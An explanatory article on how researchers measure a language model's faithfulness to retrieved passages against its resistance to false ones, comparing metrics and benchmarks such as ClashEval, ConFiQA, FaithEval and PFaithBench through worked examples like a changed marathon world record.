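# Measuring context faithfulness and resistance to misleading context in the same language model

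## What do following a document and resisting a wrong one mean, and why do they conflict?

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search component fetches documents for each question, and a language model answers with those documents in its input. Chatbots that search the web before replying work like this. The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020). In that paper's system, a retriever picked passages from 21 million hundred-word pieces of Wikipedia, and a generator, a language model with 400 million parameters, received the question and the passages together.

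Training leaves a good deal of factual knowledge in a language model's weights, which Lewis and colleagues called parametric memory. Researchers usually gauge it by closed-book accuracy, the share of questions the model answers correctly without being given a passage. On Natural Questions, a standard set of questions that people typed into a search engine, the best closed-book model in Lewis and colleagues' comparison had 11 billion parameters and scored 36.6%. Their much smaller system scored 44.5% with retrieval. Documents are also easier to replace than weights, so the system can give newer answers from a newer copy of Wikipedia without retraining.

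A model can still answer from memory after it is given documents, however. The 2020 system got 11.8% of Natural Questions items right when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer. This helps when the passages are useless, but it becomes a problem when a passage gives one answer and memory gives another. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) formalised this situation as a "knowledge conflict" in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. Later papers use the term more widely. *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, a survey by Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), also covers passages that contradict one another and memory that contradicts itself, and *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) keeps that division. The conflict between a passage and memory is the one that matters for following a document and resisting a wrong one.

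Xu and colleagues trace this conflict to two main causes. The model's memory may be out of date. Pre-training takes months, as *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) points out, and facts can change in that time, and even more so in the years a model stays in use. The passage may also be false, through error or malice. A model should follow the passage in the first case and resist it in the second, and researchers have tended to study these two demands separately.

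Context faithfulness is answering as the supplied passage says, even against memory. Robustness to misleading context is giving the correct answer although the supplied passage states a wrong one. The definition of faithfulness makes no reference to truth, and this has a consequence that surprises people on first meeting it. Longpre and colleagues took a passage saying that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917, changed "Germany" to "Taiwan", and asked whom the US fought in the First World War. In their test the ideal answer is Taiwan. (A passage that someone has edited or written to state a false answer is a counterfactual passage.) They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage, and computed a memorisation ratio:

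M = p(original) / (p(original) + p(substitute))

Here p(original) is the share of cases in which the model still answers "Germany", and p(substitute) is the share in which it answers "Taiwan". They wanted M to be low. Getting a model to put Taiwan in the First World War isn't useful in itself, but the swap is a simple stand-in for a fact that has changed, and a model that ignores the edit would presumably ignore a real update too. In a test of resistance to misinformation, "Germany" is the right answer and a high M is desirable. Researchers have continued to treat following the passage as the goal since 2021. *Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) used this kind of substitution to build 99,094 examples for training models to prefer the passage.

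### One question in four cases

A model whose training data end in 2025, asked for the men's marathon world record, will answer from memory with 2:00:35, which Kelvin Kiptum ran in Chicago in 2023. That answer was correct until 26 April 2026, when Sabastian Sawe won the London Marathon in 1:59:30 (NBC Sports, *Sabastian Sawe runs first sub-2-hour marathon race, shatters world record in London*, 2026). World Athletics has since confirmed the record (*Ratified*, 2026). The model still gives the old time because its weights have not changed.

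One passage might report Sawe's record, while another names Eliud Kipchoge as the record holder with 1:59:40. A careless website could easily make this mistake, because Kipchoge did run the distance in that time in Vienna in 2019, though not in a race or under record conditions. Varying the passage and the date of the question produces every combination of right and wrong with the same model and question.

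| Question asked in | Memory | Passage | Correct answer | What succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 2:00:35 (right) | 2:00:35 (right) | 2:00:35 | Either source |
| August 2026 | 2:00:35 (wrong) | 1:59:30 (right) | 1:59:30 | Accepting the passage |
| March 2026 | 2:00:35 (right) | 1:59:40 (wrong) | 2:00:35 | Keeping to memory |
| August 2026 | 2:00:35 (wrong) | 1:59:40 (wrong) | 1:59:30 | Neither source |

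When the document and the model's own knowledge are both right, a model that copies the document and a model that ignores it will usually both answer correctly, so the test item does little to distinguish them. When both sources are wrong, the best a model can do is decline to answer, which is a different skill from choosing between them.

In the other two cases, exactly one source is right. If the model still answers 2:00:35 in August with the report of Sawe's run in its input, it shows prior bias, because it keeps a wrong memory although the passage is right. If it answers 1:59:40 in March, it shows context bias, because it adopts a wrong passage although its memory is right. Both terms come from *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), a benchmark that measures the two errors side by side. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* found that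 models may fail to take up new information when their own wrong answer also appears in the passage. This can happen in cases like the August one, because an honest report of a broken record nearly always mentions the old record, as the NBC Sports report does.

The labels "counter-memory" and "counterfactual" are easy to confuse. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023) uses "counter-memory" for any evidence that conflicts with what the model remembers. Whether evidence is counterfactual depends instead on what is true. In August, the report on Sawe is true but counter-memory. An old page that still lists 2:00:35 is false by then, but it creates no conflict because it matches what the model remembers.

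Sorting test items into the four cases therefore requires knowing what the particular model remembers. A model trained on the autumn 2026 news would already have 1:59:30 in memory, so the same report would test nothing. Xu and colleagues advise selecting, for each model, the part of a dataset that matches its knowledge. In practice, this means running each model closed-book first.

Many evaluations report something coarser. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, asked each question twice, once with a correct passage and once with an incorrect one. The share of correct answers in the first condition is the true-context accuracy, and in the second the false-context accuracy. Each figure mixes two rows of the table. Write m for closed-book accuracy, A for the success rate when memory and passage are both right, and B for the success rate when only the passage is right.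 Then:

true-context accuracy = m × A + (1 − m) × B

B is the interesting quantity, but it has little effect on overall accuracy when the model already knows most of the answers. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4o answered 90.7% of their TriviaQA questions (general-knowledge trivia) correctly with no passage, and 96.0% with a correct passage in the prompt. The model could therefore correct itself on fewer than one question in ten. If A was 100%, B was about 57%; if A was slightly below 96%, B could have been 100%. The 96% figure is therefore compatible with a model that misses nearly half of its corrections or one that misses none.

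False-context accuracy, by contrast, has a ceiling. Huang and colleagues reason that it should not exceed closed-book accuracy, because a wrong passage cannot help a model answer a question it could not answer without one. Their own results suggest that this limit is approximate. GPT-4o mini had a closed-book accuracy of 20.0% on questions from ClashEval, but reached 25.3% with wrong passages when the prompt warned that the passage might be incorrect. Chance may account for some of the increase, and a passage with one false figure can still contain useful detail. Even so, a low false-context accuracy can mean either that the model accepts wrong passages too readily or that it could answer few of the questions without a passage.

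### Why the two abilities pull against each other

In both informative rows, the model's memorized time is 2:00:35. The passage gives 1:59:40 in March and 1:59:30 in August, each about a minute lower. The disagreement alone doesn't show which source is wrong.

Suppose, then, that a model accepts a fraction r of all passages that contradict its memory, with no means of telling the good ones from the bad:

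success when only the passage is right = r

success when only memory is right = 1 − r

The two rates add up to 1 whatever r is. Training or prompting that moves r from 0.6 to 0.9 raises one rate by 30 percentage points and lowers the other by 30, so someone who measures only the first will report a large improvement. Always accepting and never accepting each give one perfect score and one zero. Real models sometimes produce an answer found in neither source, which brings the sum below 1. The sum can exceed 1 only if the model accepts correct passages more often than false ones. This ability, called discrimination, is separate from the model's general readiness to accept. *When Context Misleads* (2026) accurately describes the tension as a trade-off between factuality and faithfulness, though better discrimination would reduce it.

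Discrimination needs some further signal, possibly the model's confidence in its own answer. Wu and colleagues found that models adopted the passage's answer less often when they had assigned a higher probability to their own closed-book answer. This is a sensible policy across many questions, because answers given with low confidence are more likely to be wrong. But it doesn't help with the marathon question, because the model's weights, and therefore its confidence, are the same in March and August. A model trained on thousands of articles about Kiptum's record will still be very confident in it long after London.

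Plausibility is another candidate. In *Task Matters* (2025), models followed their memory more as the passage became less plausible, and Wu and colleagues found that models adopted a document's figure less often as it was moved further from the truth. This tendency protects a model from absurd claims, but both times in the example are within 1% of the remembered one. The false time is 55 seconds faster and the true time is 65 seconds faster, so a rule based on distance from memory would, if anything, reject the true record first. The true passage also makes the stranger claim, since nobody had broken two hours in an official race before.

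The source looks more promising here. A race report dated 26 April 2026 describes an event after the training data ended, so the model's having no memory of it is not evidence against the report. The Vienna run took place in 2019, well within the period the training data covers and four years before Kiptum's record. If the model also remembers that the Vienna time did not count as a record, it has a reason to reject the passage. All this depends on the passage's date being accurate, and someone trying to mislead the model can forge it.

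Huang and colleagues want models to have "situated faithfulness", meaning that a model weighs its confidence in its memory against its confidence in the passage and answers correctly whichever of the two is right. This is a reasonable goal for a general question-answering system, but not for every task. A lawyer who asks what a contract says wants its contents, including its errors. *Task Matters* makes the general point that the same passage can help or harm depending on whether the task calls for the text or for background knowledge. A joint test of the two abilities assumes that the user wants the truth about the world.

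### Three abilities that share the name robustness

Papers on retrieval use "robustness" to mean at least three things, and a good score on one is weak evidence of a good score on the others. *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tests all three under separate names.

They define noise robustness as a model's ability to find the answer when some of the documents it is given do not contain it. For a question about the 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature, the noise might be reports on the 2021 prize. ChatGPT's accuracy on their English questions fell from 96.33% with no noise documents to 76.00% when these made up 80% of the input. *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training* (2024) goes further by including passages unrelated to the question, which it takes from the search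 results for other questions.

Negative rejection means declining to answer when none of the documents contains the answer. To test it, Chen and colleagues gave the model only noisy documents and counted how often it replied that the information was insufficient.

Counterfactual robustness concerns documents that state something false. To test it, Chen and colleagues chose questions the model could already answer, changed the answers in the documents, and warned the model in the prompt that documents might contain errors. The March row of the table with the Kipchoge passage corresponds to this case. This is the sense of robustness that belongs in a joint test with context faithfulness.

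Abstaining and ignoring irrelevant text can conflict. One experiment in *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) gave a model three true but off-topic passages per question and instructed it to answer only from the context. The model abstained in all 147 runs. Without any context, and with a necessarily different instruction, it had answered 83.7% of the questions correctly. The model would get full marks on a test of abstention and zero on a test of ignoring irrelevant text. Recent benchmarks increasingly make such distinctions. *RAGStress* (2026), for example, groups factual corruption and contradiction separately from failures of relevance.

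Context faithfulness and resistance to false passages are worth measuring together because both concern passages that answer the question. Irrelevant text doesn't, so a model can learn to ignore it without becoming less willing to accept a correction. But a false passage about the marathon record has the same form as a true one, so a model that learns to reject the false one may also become less willing to accept the true one.

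## What does a score on only one of the two abilities hide?

Most commonly used scores measure either a model's readiness to follow a passage or its ability to resist a false one. One way to check such a score is to look for a simple policy that would earn full marks. If a model can earn them without ever weighing the passage against its memory, a high score isn't evidence that it can tell good passages from bad ones.

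### Scores that reward following the passage

In the 2021 test, a model that always copies its answer from the passage has a memorisation ratio of zero, the best possible score. The ratio leaves out any answer that is neither the original nor the substitute, so a model that gives the substitute once and nonsense in the other 99 cases also scores zero. Longpre and colleagues saw a milder version of this in extractive models, which can only answer by copying a stretch of the passage. These models had a negligible ratio, yet they gave some third answer to at least 15% of the edited passages, and to 27% on news articles, although they had answered all of these questions correctly before the edit.

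A low ratio can also mean that the model never knew the original answer. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) notes that this may be true of some questions with the lowest ratios. Keeping only questions that the model first answered correctly doesn't rule this out, because the model was then given the original passage and could have found the answer there.

*Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) applied the ratio to a model that reads many passages at once. After the model was trained on several passages per question, its ratio was below 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on TriviaQA. The paper views these low ratios favorably because the model was relying on its evidence. They also mean that when the model gave one of the two answers, it nearly always gave the false one.

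Later tests usually report how often a model gives the passage's answer. Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Context-DPO*, introduced ConFiQA, a set of 18,000 questions about well-known people, places and things. They had GPT-4 write a true description of each subject and then swapped in false facts. One passage makes the footballer Bobby Moore an American and Željko Komšić, a Bosnian politician, the president of the United States. A model that has to name the head of state of Moore's country should answer Komšić, and "Charles III" counts as stubborn. The main score is:

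P_c = responses that give the passage's answer / all responses

A score for context faithfulness alone does not count responses that also contain the true answer. A model that repeats the passage's claim and then points out the mistake would get no credit, while one that always repeats the passage without comment would get full marks.

The other widely used set is part of *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025), where about 1,000 of the 4,900 items are counterfactual. For these, Ming and colleagues took multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren and had a language model write several paragraphs of invented evidence for a wrong option. In one item, the question is why a tree branch floats, the passage describes shipbuilders working with magnetised wood, and the answer marked correct is that wood is magnetic. The score is accuracy against these false answers, so a model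 that always copies the passage's answer gets full marks here too. That model would fail FaithEval's other two tasks, where the right response is "unknown" because the passage lacks the answer, or "conflict" because the documents disagree. But none of the three tasks gives credit for overruling a passage.

Both sets remain in use. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (2025) evaluates models on ConFiQA, on FaithEval's counterfactual task and on 2,773 Natural Questions items edited with the 2021 method. *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety and security tests, includes FaithEval and describes it as measuring strict adherence to the context even when the context is flawed.

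A different kind of faithfulness score needs no false passages at all. An automated judge splits an answer into claims and checks each one against the passage:

faithfulness = claims that the passage supports / all claims in the answer

*Luna* (2024) trains a small model to mark the supported parts of a response, and equates this notion of support with the answer-faithfulness metrics of RAGAS and ARES, two frameworks for evaluating retrieval systems automatically. Some judges give a single verdict instead. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) instructs its judge to fail an answer that contradicts the context or adds information beyond it. The judge receives the question, the context and the answer, but no answer key, so the score is practical for a live system, where nobody has written the correct answers in advance.

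A faithfulness score also doesn't measure whether an answer is true. When the March marathon question comes with the passage that names Eliud Kipchoge as the record holder, the answer "Kipchoge, in 1:59:40" scores 100% because the passage supports both of its claims. The correct answer, "Kiptum, in 2:00:35", scores zero. Quoting any sentence of the passage word for word also scores 100%, even if it doesn't answer the question.

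### Scores that reward resisting it

The counterfactual-robustness test of Chen and colleagues has the opposite bias. It has 100 questions in English and 100 in Chinese, and it mainly compares a model's accuracy with false documents to its accuracy without documents. ChatGPT answered 89% of the English questions correctly without documents and 9% with false ones. Chen and colleagues tested only models that got more than 70% right from memory, since the drop means little for a model that doesn't know the answers. But a model could avoid the drop entirely by ignoring the documents. Wu and colleagues make this objection to any dataset that only tests whether a model rejects wrong context.

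Chen and colleagues added two further scores. The error detection rate is the share of responses in which the model reports factual errors in the documents, and the error correction rate is the share of those in which it then gives the right answer. Since every question in this part of the benchmark comes with false documents, a model that always reported errors would have a perfect detection rate. ChatGPT detected errors in about 7% of the English cases. Its correction rate was higher, at 57.14%, but that figure is consistent with only four correct answers out of seven.

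The same benchmark's test of noise robustness includes questions with true documents, but Chen and colleagues built those questions from recent news so that the models would not already know the answers. A model could therefore do well on both parts by answering from memory when it remembers an answer and from the document when it doesn't. It would never correct a wrong memory, so in August it would still give Kiptum's time as the record.

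### Four policies on the same questions

A small calculation shows how far these scores can disagree. Suppose a model has a closed-book accuracy of 60% and receives each question twice, once with a correct passage and once with a false one. It always identifies the passage's answer correctly, and the false answer never matches its own wrong answer. It could follow one of four policies: always giving the passage's answer, always giving its own, picking one of the two at random with equal probability, or choosing perfectly. A model that chooses perfectly uses the right source whenever there is one and the passage when neither is right.

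With correct passages, the coin-tosser gets right the 60 questions in 100 that it can answer without a passage, plus half of the other 40, for a score of 80%. With false passages, it keeps its correct answer on half of the 60, for a score of 30%. The other percentages are calculated the same way.

| Policy | Closed-book accuracy | True-context accuracy | False-context accuracy | False passages repeated | Memorisation ratio |
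|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow | 60 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Always ignore | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 100 |
| Toss a coin | 60 | 80 | 30 | 50 | 43 |
| Perfect choice | 60 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60 |

A model that always follows the context ties on true-context accuracy with one that chooses perfectly when to follow it, and a model that always ignores the context ties with the perfect chooser on false-context accuracy. ConFiQA and FaithEval's counterfactual task measure the share of false passages a model repeats, as would a claim-checking judge on one-claim answers to false passages. The model that always follows the context has the highest score on this measure, with no ties, and it also has the best memorisation ratio.

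Perfect choice comes third on both of those last two scores, behind the coin. Declining to answer when neither source was right would arguably be better behaviour, but it would make both scores even worse. Perfect choice would then repeat no false passages, so its memorisation ratio would be 100%, the same as that of the model that never reads anything. Perfect choice is alone in first place only when true-context and false-context accuracy are taken together, because no other policy reaches 100 on the first and 60 on the second.

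Real models show similar reversals on a related pair of abilities. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) object that existing tests usually use different questions for different conditions, which makes it impossible to see whether a model changes its behaviour when the passage changes. They gave 39 models the same questions, once with a passage that contained the answer and once with a passage that didn't. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct answered only 12% of the questions when the passage lacked the answer, the lowest rate of all 39 models, but it also refused 48% when the passage contained the answer. Qwen3-1.7B in its reasoning mode refused only 1% of the answerable questions but answered 85% of the unanswerable ones. A test of either condition alone would put one of these two models at the top. The figures measure whether models answer or abstain, not how they handle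 false passages.

The closed-book column of the table is the same for every policy, so a closed-book test, which researchers sometimes use to check that a gain in faithfulness did no harm, can't detect a change of policy. Bi and colleagues trained models on pairs of responses to ConFiQA-style passages, rewarding the response that followed the passage over the one that kept to the facts. On the single-step questions, the rate at which Qwen2-7B gave the passage's answer rose from 24.0% to 74.3%. They then ran the models without passages on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Accuracy barely changed on average, and they concluded that the improvement was "decoupled" from factuality. This shows that the training left the model's memory largely intact, but a model that switched from always ignoring passages to always following them would pass the same check. The effect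 on accuracy under false passages can be measured only with the passages present. Their ConFiQA results include this measurement, and Qwen2-7B's share of true answers under false passages fell from 43.3% to 11.6%.

### The same answer, marked right and wrong

Bi and colleagues count that fall as part of the success, but it would be a loss on a test of truthfulness. The same response to the same prompt may therefore be a success or a loss, depending on what the test's designers assumed the passage was for.

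The choice of label can turn a ranking of models upside down. Among the eight models that Bi and colleagues first ran on ConFiQA's single-step questions, Llama 2 7B came first and GPT-4o last:

| Model | Gives the passage's false answer | Gives the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5% | 25.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 55.3% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 27.4% | 48.3% |
| GPT-4o | 12.1% | 56.7% |

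If someone had planted these passages to mislead the models, GPT-4o would be the best of the eight and Llama 2 7B the worst. Bi and colleagues find it counterintuitive that larger and more advanced models tend to be less faithful, and suggest that such models are more confident in their own knowledge. Longpre and colleagues saw the same pattern in 2021. On questions like those in its training data, their model's memorisation ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as its size grew from 60 million parameters to 11 billion. A stronger tendency to ignore context would explain these results, and so would a better ability to detect false statements. ConFiQA can't separate the two explanations because all its passages contain false facts, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4o would also ignore true corrections.

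Longpre and colleagues judged the same behaviour differently within one paper. In one experiment they replaced answers with something of the wrong type, such as a person's name where a number belonged. When the original answer was numerical and the replacement was text, the model kept the original at least 83% of the time on questions close to its training data. Everywhere else in the paper they treated keeping the original answer this often as a fault, but here they allowed that the model might have good reason to doubt the passage, and suggested that such models may be partly robust to misinformation.

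Conversely, methods that make a model more truthful can make it less faithful to its context. In *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?*, Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined methods that adjust a model's internal signals or output probabilities to make it state what it knows more accurately. One of them, TruthX, raised Llama 2 7B's score on TruthfulQA from 37.6% to 54.2%. They then gave the model prompts containing altered facts, such as that the official language of the United States is German, and asked questions whose answers depended on them. With three worked examples in the prompt, TruthX lowered accuracy on these questions from 68.5% to 26.7%. A paper that reported only one of these tests would show either the gain or the loss, but not both.

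The second result could also reflect weaker reasoning, since those questions take several steps. But accuracy also fell, from 54.5% to 22.6%, with a method that breaks each question into single steps. The probability of the remembered answer also rose, while that of the new answer dropped. So the model does seem to have become less likely to rely on information in the prompt. Whether that is a loss depends on whether the new facts are real updates, and in this test they weren't.

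The same difficulty arises when a passage lacks the answer. If the model still answers correctly, Zhang and colleagues count this as "internal knowledge leakage", because their models should answer strictly from the context. An ordinary question-answering test would mark the answer correct.

### The case for testing one ability at a time

Researchers have good reasons to test a model with false passages and reward it for following them. If a passage changes a fact that the model knows, the answer shows whether the model used the passage, and researchers can easily make such changes for thousands of questions. Ming and colleagues argue that earlier benchmarks often mixed up faithfulness and factuality, and a test with a known false answer separates the two. They also instruct the model to use only the information in the context, though this wording can itself change the scores. Under that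 instruction, "wood is magnetic" correctly reports what the passage claims, and a model that answers otherwise has not followed the instruction.

In many applications, the document also determines the right answer, as the contract does for the lawyer. An insurer's assistant should quote the excess stated in the customer's policy, even if the model learned a different figure in training. Ming and colleagues mention healthcare, finance and law as fields where unsupported answers are especially harmful. Chen and colleagues, who built a test of resistance, acknowledge that retrieval-augmented generation wasn't designed to correct errors in documents. The method assumes that the model lacks the knowledge and needs the documents to supply it. They keep the test anyway because the internet contains so much fake news.

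This defence covers claims about the skill that the test isolates, but not advice about language models in general. *Context-DPO* gives such general advice when it recommends training for context faithfulness as a standard part of preparing a model for use, though it acknowledges that the method has not been extensively validated in typical retrieval settings. The faithfulness score may be enough for the insurer, which supplies its own documents. But the same model may also run a chatbot that searches the open web, where some pages will be wrong, and the developer who trains the model usually can't know which of these uses it will have.

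## How do existing benchmarks test both abilities in one model?

Scoring both abilities requires a test with both correct and false passages. ClashEval, the source of the terms "prior bias" and "context bias", includes both. Wu and colleagues built it by collecting web pages and having GPT-4o write a question and answer from each. Their paper reports 1,294 questions, but its counts for the six subject areas add up to 1,278: 249 on drug dosages from UpToDate (a reference site for clinicians), 238 on Associated Press stories from March 2024, 191 on Olympic records, and 200 each on years, people's names and places from Wikipedia.

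Each question comes with its original passage and several copies altered to be wrong by different amounts. Wu and colleagues multiplied the dosages, records and news figures by ten factors ranging from 0.1 to 10. They shifted years by up to 100 in either direction, in steps of 20. For names and places, they made a slight, a significant and a comical change. "Bob Green" might become "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn Grevalle" or "Blob Lawnface", and Miami might become Fort Lauderdale, the invented town of Marisole, or "Miameme".

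A model first answers each question from memory, which establishes what it knows, and then answers again with a passage in the prompt.

### What the reported biases count

Wu and colleagues define three metrics:

accuracy = right answers / items where memory or the passage is right

context bias = wrong answers / items where only memory is right

prior bias = wrong answers / items where only the passage is right

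The published numbers don't quite match these definitions. The table shows the paper's summary figures beside the more detailed rates they appear to come from. The "any wrong answer" column shows what context bias would be under the written definition.

| Model | Took the wrong passage | Reported context bias | Any wrong answer | Took the right passage | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
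| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 15.7% | 41.5% | 90.1% | 74.3% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 20.1% | 56.4% | 88.1% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 24.5% | 61.2% | 86.0% | 62.4% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 30.4% | 67.3% | 90.3% | 61.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 31.3% | 76.3% | 84.1% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3 | 52.9% | 26.4% | 79.2% | 79.3% | 50.0% |

When only its memory was right, Claude Opus gave the false passage's answer 31.3% of the time, but the paper reports a context bias of 15.7%, about half that rate. Both biases are halved in this way for all six models. The halving would make sense if the reported figures were shares of all conflict items, with the two kinds of conflict equally common. Out of 100 such items, only Opus's memory would be right in 50, and it would give the false passage's answer in about 16 of those. However, the halved figure is not the quantity the paper defines, and the paper uses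 both. Its abstract states that models override their own correct knowledge "over 60% of the time", which is GPT-4o's unhalved rate, while its summary table lists 30.4% for GPT-4o. Anyone comparing the 15.7% with a rate from another benchmark would think Opus gave the false answer half as often as it did.

The definition also counts every wrong answer, whereas the reported bias counts only answers that match the passage, and this changes the ranking. Llama-3 has a lower reported context bias than GPT-4o, which makes it look more resistant, but when only its memory was right, it gave an answer found in neither source 26.3% of the time. Counting those answers as errors ranks it last. Prior bias has the same problem. Opus has a reported prior bias of 2.1%, but when only the passage was right, it stuck to its wrong memory 4.2% of the time and answered wrongly for any reason 9.9% of the time.

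Reported accuracy is the average of two success rates, one for keeping a correct answer from memory and one for accepting a correct passage. A model that couldn't tell good passages from bad ones would score at most 50%. Llama-3 scored 50.0%, and Wu and colleagues describe it and GPT-3.5 as near random. That seems a little harsh on Llama-3, which took the passage's answer more often when the passage was right (79.3%) than when it was wrong (52.9%). Its accuracy was low largely because some of its answers came from neither memory nor the passage.

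Some of that 26-point gap may arise because the two rates come from different questions. A question the model can answer from memory can only test resistance, and one it can't answer can only test correction. The marathon question is an exception because the correct answer changed in April 2026 and the model's memory didn't. In ClashEval the two sets of questions also differ in subject. Judging by its closed-book scores, GPT-4o knew the answers to about 597 questions, only 21 of them about news. Of the roughly 681 it didn't know, 217 were about news. Models may trust a news report more readily than a page of drug dosages, and that difference would look like an ability to spot errors.

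All six models were available by mid-2024 and newer ones have since replaced them, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The scores also come from one passage per question under one standard prompt, and Wu and colleagues found that adding documents or changing the prompt wording changed how often models followed the passage.

Some evidence suggests that newer models have become less likely to accept what they read. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested how faithfully Claude Sonnet reported the claims in a source. With a direct prompt, the model reported claims as written 66.7% of the time when they conflicted with its beliefs and about 99% of the time when they agreed. With a prompt for step-by-step reasoning, these figures fell to 10.3% and 42.4%. The paper attributes the drop for agreeing sources to a suspicion that the model also applied to correct but counterintuitive claims.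 The gap between the two kinds of source stayed at about 32 points, so reasoning seems to have made the model less likely to accept sources in general without making it more selective. Because the test measures reporting, it doesn't show how often the model would answer correctly after reading a false passage.

### The size of the error and the confidence of the model

In ClashEval, models adopted an altered value less often the further it was from the truth. Because the passages are wrong by known amounts, Wu and colleagues could fit straight lines to this decline. The models that did better overall had lower adoption rates to begin with, and their rates also fell more steeply. For the same size of change, Claude Opus adopted the false value 30% less often than GPT-4o.

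An average score therefore depends on how absurd the test's false passages are. ClashEval changes numbers by at least 20%. A cut of that size would turn the remembered marathon record of 2:00:35 into 1:36:28, which anyone who follows running would reject at once. The false time of 1:59:40 is far closer to the truth than any altered figure in the test. ClashEval's average includes figures ten times too large, so it probably overstates how well a model would resist the kind of mistake found on a careless website.

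Wu and colleagues also measured confidence, using the average probability that a model assigned to the words of its closed-book answer. They could do this only for GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3, which make those probabilities available. In every subject area, adoption fell as confidence rose, with slopes between −0.1 and −0.45. At the steepest slope, adoption fell by 4.5 percentage points for each 10-point rise in confidence. At the shallowest, going from no confidence to complete confidence would lower adoption by only 10 points.

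A more confident model isn't necessarily more accurate, either. Llama-3 gave its closed-book answers an average probability of 0.73 and got 22.8% right, while GPT-4o averaged 0.68 and got 46.7% right. If Llama-3 relied more on its confidence, it would often stick with a wrong answer from memory. Wu and colleagues did raise accuracy with a rule that compares a model's confidence with and without the passage, though prior bias also rose.

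### Two passages for every question

ClashEval's conditional rates compare models on different questions, since each model knows different things. Huang and colleagues avoid this because their true-context and false-context accuracy cover every question for every model. Their headline score, which they call overall situated faithfulness, is a simple average:

overall score = (true-context accuracy + false-context accuracy) / 2

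Closed-book accuracy, m, limits false-context accuracy, so the overall score cannot exceed (1 + m) / 2. A model with 60% closed-book accuracy can score at most 80%.

The six datasets include TriviaQA, Natural Questions and ClashEval. PopQA adds questions about obscure subjects that models are less likely to have memorised, and FreshQA has questions whose answers change over time. In most of these datasets, a language model wrote the false passages by altering correct ones, so models might respond differently to mistakes that people make.

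Huang and colleagues' own dataset, RedditQA, addresses that worry. A classifier picked out Reddit posts containing factual claims. GPT-4o judged which claims might be inaccurate and wrote a multiple-choice question for each of those, with the correct answer, the post's wrong answer and two other plausible options. Human annotators then checked that an authoritative source supported the correct answer and that the post led to the wrong one.

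The baseline prompt contains the passage, an instruction to use it, and three worked examples. The table gives results averaged over the six datasets. The true-context and false-context columns and the ceilings are calculated from the paper's figures.

| Model | Closed-book accuracy | True-context accuracy | False-context accuracy | Overall score | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 47.4 | 91.8 | 10.2 | 51.0 | 73.7 |
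| GPT-4o mini | 59.0 | 93.3 | 10.1 | 51.7 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4o | 70.8 | 92.6 | 15.2 | 53.9 | 85.4 |

GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini both did worse with passages than without them. GPT-4o would have scored 70.8 instead of 53.9 if it had ignored every passage. A model that always follows the passage scores 50, however much it knows, and all three models scored within four points of that. GPT-4o knew far more than Llama-3-8B, but most of what it knew made no difference once a passage was in the prompt.

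The comparison with closed-book accuracy depends on how hard the questions are and on the test's even split between correct and incorrect passages. Llama-3-8B answered fewer than half of the questions correctly from memory, so the passages improved its accuracy. On the ClashEval questions, GPT-4o mini's accuracy rose from only 20.0% closed-book to 48.7% with passages. Huang and colleagues also tested several methods that compare a model's confidence in its memory with its confidence in the passage, and the best of them raised GPT-4o's accuracy well above its closed-book score.

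The human-written posts misled the models about as much as the synthetic passages did. GPT-4o answered 84.1% of the RedditQA questions correctly from memory and 12.5% after reading the mistaken post. Random guessing among the four options would score 25%, so the posts led the model to one particular wrong answer rather than just confusing it.

The two benchmarks overlap on ClashEval's questions, but their results for GPT-4o don't agree well. In Wu and colleagues' data, GPT-4o kept a correct memory 32.7% of the time when the passage was false. On questions from the same source, Huang and colleagues found that it answered 39.0% correctly without a passage and 24.7% correctly with a false one. If the 32.7% rate held there too, GPT-4o must have correctly answered about a fifth of the questions it had missed without a passage, while reading a passage with the wrong answer. More likely, the model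 resisted false passages more often in the second test. The prompt, the sample of questions and the choice of altered passages could each explain the difference, which is a reason not to treat either figure as a fixed property of the model.

### Scoring the pair as a unit

PFaithBench, the 2026 benchmark on which Zhang and colleagues tested their 39 models, has 3,344 items, each with a passage that is sufficient to answer a question and a nearly identical one that is not. It can score a model's responses to the two passages together. For questions that need facts from several documents, Zhang and colleagues replaced one essential document with an irrelevant one. For the rest, a language model rewrote the passage to remove or blur the key fact, and two postgraduate students discarded the rewrites that still revealed the answer.

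Their strictest score counts a question only if the model answers correctly with the sufficient passage and abstains with the insufficient one:

strict accuracy = questions with both responses right / all questions

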